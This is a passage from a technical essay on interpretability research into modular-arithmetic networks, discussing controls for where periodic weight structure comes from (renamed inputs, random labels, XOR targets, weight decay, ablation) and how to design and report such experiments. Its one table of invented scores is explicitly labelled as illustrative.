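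For some networks, this result can be proved. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) shows that gradient training of a two-layer network with quadratic activations works the same way however the numbers are named, and extends the proof to Adam. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that rotating the coordinates can affect Adam but reordering them does not. If the experimenter also swaps the initial weights of 1 and 2, training produces the same network with the weights of 1 and 2 swapped. The test can still catch mistakes, such as code that selects training pairs in numerical order.

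The argument fails if the inputs already have an order. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network that received each number as a shifted copy of one pattern made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest waves first, so the inputs helped determine which frequencies appeared. Numbers in ordinary text also carry information about their order, as the periodic embeddings of language models show.

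### Different targets, different patterns

Multiplication is a natural renaming experiment. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and we can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 3 × 4 becomes $2^3\times2^2=2^5$, which leaves a remainder of 2. If the order comes from the targets, a network trained on multiplication should have waves along the sequence 1, 2, 4, 3.

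*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found what this predicts in a learning method that isn't a neural network. Once the numbers were ordered by their exponents, the method's matrices for multiplication contained circulant blocks, like the table of months in the section on language models. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which applies the idea to transformers, cites an earlier report that transformers trained on multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear sparse pattern. An analyst who keeps the numbers in their ordinary order could easily miss the structure this way.

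Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, changed the target more radically. They first derived the waves for addition from the training data alone. For a fixed $a$, the correct answers are the values of $b$ shifted by $a$. Every such shift is a circulant matrix, so its eigenvectors are the Fourier waves. They then replaced addition with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ.

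For XOR, the shared eigenvectors are Hadamard patterns, which contain only +1 and −1 (up to scale). For four numbers, they are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). When Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR with 64 numbers, neurons that each concentrated on a single Hadamard pattern did emerge and grow. This is strong evidence that the structure comes from the task, because one-hot inputs have neither binary structure nor circular order. The derivation assumes small weights, so it applies mainly to early training.

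The targets explain why the weights form waves, but not why they have particular frequencies. Renaming every number $a$ as $2a$ keeps correct sums correct, since $2a+2b=2(a+b)$, but with $p=113$ it also turns a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 7. When the modulus is prime, any nonzero frequency can be turned into any other by choosing the right multiplier. The full addition table therefore does not favor 14 over 7, and the choice must come from the initial weights or the random sample of training pairs. In four further runs with other random seeds, Nanda and colleagues found a different set of three or four key frequencies each time.

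### The remaining controls

A convenient score for the other controls is the share of a neuron's wave strength that lies at its strongest frequency, where strength means squared amplitude and the constant part doesn't count. Wang and colleagues use this measure. It is 1 for a pure wave. For independent normal weights with $n$ possible frequencies, its expected value is

$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right),$$

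which is 0.08 for $p=113$ but 0.27 for $p=23$. A score of 0.3 would be striking in the larger network and unremarkable in the smaller one.

In the next table, "argued" means that the result rests on reasoning and not on an experiment.

| Control | Result for modular addition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Score of about 0.08 for $p=113$ | Argued |
| Shuffling which number has which embedding | Periodicity disappears, singular values stay the same | Argued |
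| Random-matrix theory | About ten outliers in the neuron-to-output matrix, no information about order | Rank published, rest argued |
| Renaming the numbers | The circle follows the names | Proved for some two-layer networks |
| Changed target | XOR gives Hadamard patterns | Published |
| Random labels | Neurons that memorise wrong labels are less periodic | Partly published |
| No weight decay | Depends on the network, the loss and the amount of data | Published |
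| Ablation | Performance depends on the key frequencies | Published |

Shuffling the embeddings only exchanges whole columns of the matrix, which is why the singular values stay the same.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks with 500 neurons to add modulo 97. They used half of all pairs for training and gave 35% of those random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong labels and still got nearly all the unseen pairs right. Its neurons fell into a periodic group and a non-periodic one. Removing the least periodic neurons first reduced accuracy on the wrong labels but not on unseen pairs. Removing the most periodic neurons first reduced accuracy on unseen pairs instead.

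This is close to having a trained network and its random-label control in one set of weights, with the same inputs and optimiser. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that memorising and generalising remain deeply entangled at the level of neurons. Doshi and colleagues found that, with little or no weight decay, the non-periodic neurons also cancel unwanted terms that the periodic ones produce.

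To test use in a different way, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the ReLU in every neuron with another function. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but with functions such as $x$ and $x^3$ it fell to about 4%, which is chance for $p=23$. The network therefore needs the symmetric part of ReLU, which can produce the products in the addition formulas because $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$.

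### Weight decay and initial weights as joint causes

The analysis by Wang and colleagues also shows how several causes can combine. In a two-layer network, each neuron has weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the answer. While the weights are small, the strength of a frequency in each set grows roughly in proportion to the product of its strengths in the other two, and weight decay shrinks all three. If the three strengths are equal and the waves are aligned, a single equation describes them:

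$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda x.$$

Here $x$ is the strength, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $C$ depends on the activation function, among other things. Suppose $C=1$ and two frequencies in one neuron start at 0.12 and 0.08. Without decay, they reach 3 and 0.22 by time 8, so the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to over 13. The initial weights therefore determine which frequency dominates, and weight decay can remove the other. If $\lambda=0.1$, a frequency grows only if it starts above 0.1, so the one that starts at 0.08 shrinks toward zero.

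If a share $\alpha$ of the labels is random, Wang and colleagues estimate that $C$ in the same equation becomes $(1-\alpha)C$. With entirely random labels, the growth term is zero on average, so decay does not favour any wave. The theory therefore predicts that decay makes the weights much more periodic when the labels follow a rule than when they are random.

Experiments confirm that weight decay matters. When Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer without it, the network never generalised, and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit didn't form. Replacing decay with an L1 penalty didn't help. Networks trained with dropout instead did generalise, but their embeddings were much less concentrated on a few frequencies. Their Gini coefficients, where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean highly concentrated, were 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for a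 range of networks trained with weight decay. So a transformer can learn modular addition without such concentrated embeddings.

The networks of Doshi and colleagues generalised without weight decay. They had more training data, a quadratic activation function and squared error as the loss. When the researchers switched to the usual loss for classifiers, the networks needed more regularisation. With a decay of 15, the networks did not fit the wrong labels, and almost all their neurons became periodic. With a decay of 20, they first generalised, then stopped generalising as their weights collapsed. Weight decay therefore causes the waves in only some setups.

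### A two-by-two experiment

To find out how two causes combine, researchers have to vary both. Here, they would train networks on real or random targets, with or without weight decay, and compute the periodicity score for each. The following scores are invented:

| | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|
| **Real targets** | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| **Random targets** | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Decay raises the score by 0.50 with real targets but by only 0.05 with random ones. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

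$$(0.80-0.30)-(0.25-0.20)=0.45.$$

How much of the total rise, from 0.20 to 0.80, is due to the task and how much to decay depends on which of them one adds first.

| Added first | Rise credited to the task | Rise credited to decay |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Decay | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The task adds 0.10 by itself, decay adds 0.05 by itself, and another 0.45 appears only when both are present. The task therefore gets 17% of the credit in one row and 92% in the other. Averaging the rows gives 0.325 for the task and 0.275 for decay, but this divides the interaction equally, and no measurement supports an equal split.

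An interaction can also depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If the four scores were 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, decay would add 0.4 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, but it would double the score in both. Researchers should therefore report all four scores, not only the interaction. They also need several runs per cell. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, five runs per cell give the interaction a standard error of about 0.09.

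Differences in performance between the networks can confound the comparison. Trained on 30% of the pairs, the network with real targets and no decay would probably memorise its training data, so its low score might reflect a failure to learn addition rather than the lack of decay itself. Repeating the experiment with enough data for both real-target networks to generalise would separate the two explanations. Strong decay can also stop a network from fitting random labels at all, so every score should be reported with training accuracy.

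Random labels remove more than the circular order, because they also destroy the rule that $a+b=b+a$. Some networks have this rule built in. The network in He et al. first adds the embeddings of the two numbers, so it always gives $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ the same answer and cannot fit different random labels for the two. Giving both pairs the same random label would keep this rule and remove only the rest of the task's structure.

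Doshi and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. They trained networks with 0 to 90% wrong labels at several strengths of weight decay. But their main comparison of periodicity across those strengths used 35% wrong labels, so it doesn't cover the cells with entirely random targets.

### Order, cost and reporting

When the controls are ordered by how much compute they need, ablation comes earlier because it needs no retraining. The run counts below assume five runs per condition, which is enough to detect a large difference but too few to reach a $\hat p$ of 0.05 with the formula used for untrained networks.

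| Step | New training runs |
|---|---|
| Check that rescaling neurons doesn't change the score | 0 |
| Compare with untrained networks, shuffled weights and random-matrix theory | 0 |
| Ablate the structure, with matched random ablations | 0 |
| Repeat the original training with new seeds | 5 |
| Train on random labels | 5 |
| Train on a changed target | 5 |
| Train without weight decay, or with another optimiser | 5 per setting |
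| Complete the two-by-two experiment | 5 |

The last step is cheap because the earlier ones have already filled three of the four cells. Only random targets without decay are missing.

Someone who only wants to know whether the network uses a structure can stop after the ablations. If untrained networks have the same structure as the trained one, there is little reason to retrain anything to explain where it came from. If the structure varies greatly between seeds, it makes sense to check which of its features are stable before changing the target. In modular addition, the stable feature would be the presence of waves, not the frequency 14.

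Combining the controls takes little compute for small networks. For each of several regularisation settings, Doshi and colleagues trained a grid of 323 networks with different amounts of data and label noise. All the grids together took 72 hours on one consumer graphics card, or less than 14 minutes per network on average. At that rate, the 20 networks of a two-by-two experiment would take under five hours.

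Researchers should report the score's exact definition and every other score or setting they tried, since an unreported search can make noise look like structure. For each control, they should give the number of runs, the spread between them, the performance on training and unseen data, and whether the comparison was at equal steps, loss or weight norm. They should also include runs that failed or collapsed and list the rival causes that nobody tested.

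### Models that are too large to retrain

Few people can retrain a frontier language model even once, but if its weights are public, they can still run the first three steps. Ablation tests whether the model uses the structure, just as directly as in a small network. Without retraining, they need other evidence about where the structure came from.

Public checkpoints let an analyst see when a structure formed, and Pythia's include the initial weights, so the analyst can track a score from the start of training. But timing needs careful interpretation, because a structure can form well before performance improves. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the circuit was forming thousands of epochs before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. An analyst who saw only the accuracy curve and the waves in the embeddings might have concluded that the two were unrelated.

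If developers have released several runs of the same model with different seeds, comparing them can separate stable features from accidents of the initial weights. The score has to allow for differences that don't change the algorithm, such as which frequencies a network uses. Measuring only the strength at frequency 14 would wrongly suggest that Nanda and colleagues' other four networks had no structure, even though all four used the same algorithm.

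Researchers can retrain small replicas of a large model with different data or a different target, as Fu and colleagues did with models of 300 million parameters to study number embeddings. But a small model may solve the task differently, since changing only the width can switch a network between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Keeping the training settings the same doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned to add modulo 113 after a delay and modulo 401 immediately with a weight decay of 1, but learned to add modulo 53 only when the researchers raised the decay to 5. Training replicas of several sizes is safer than training one. If the effect of changing the target stays about the same as the replicas grow, it is more likely to hold for the large model, though the extrapolation could still fail.

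Another option is to train the released model further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit under weight decay. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data. Such an experiment shows which conditions maintain a structure, but different conditions may have created it, particularly if it formed early and the rest of the network developed around it.
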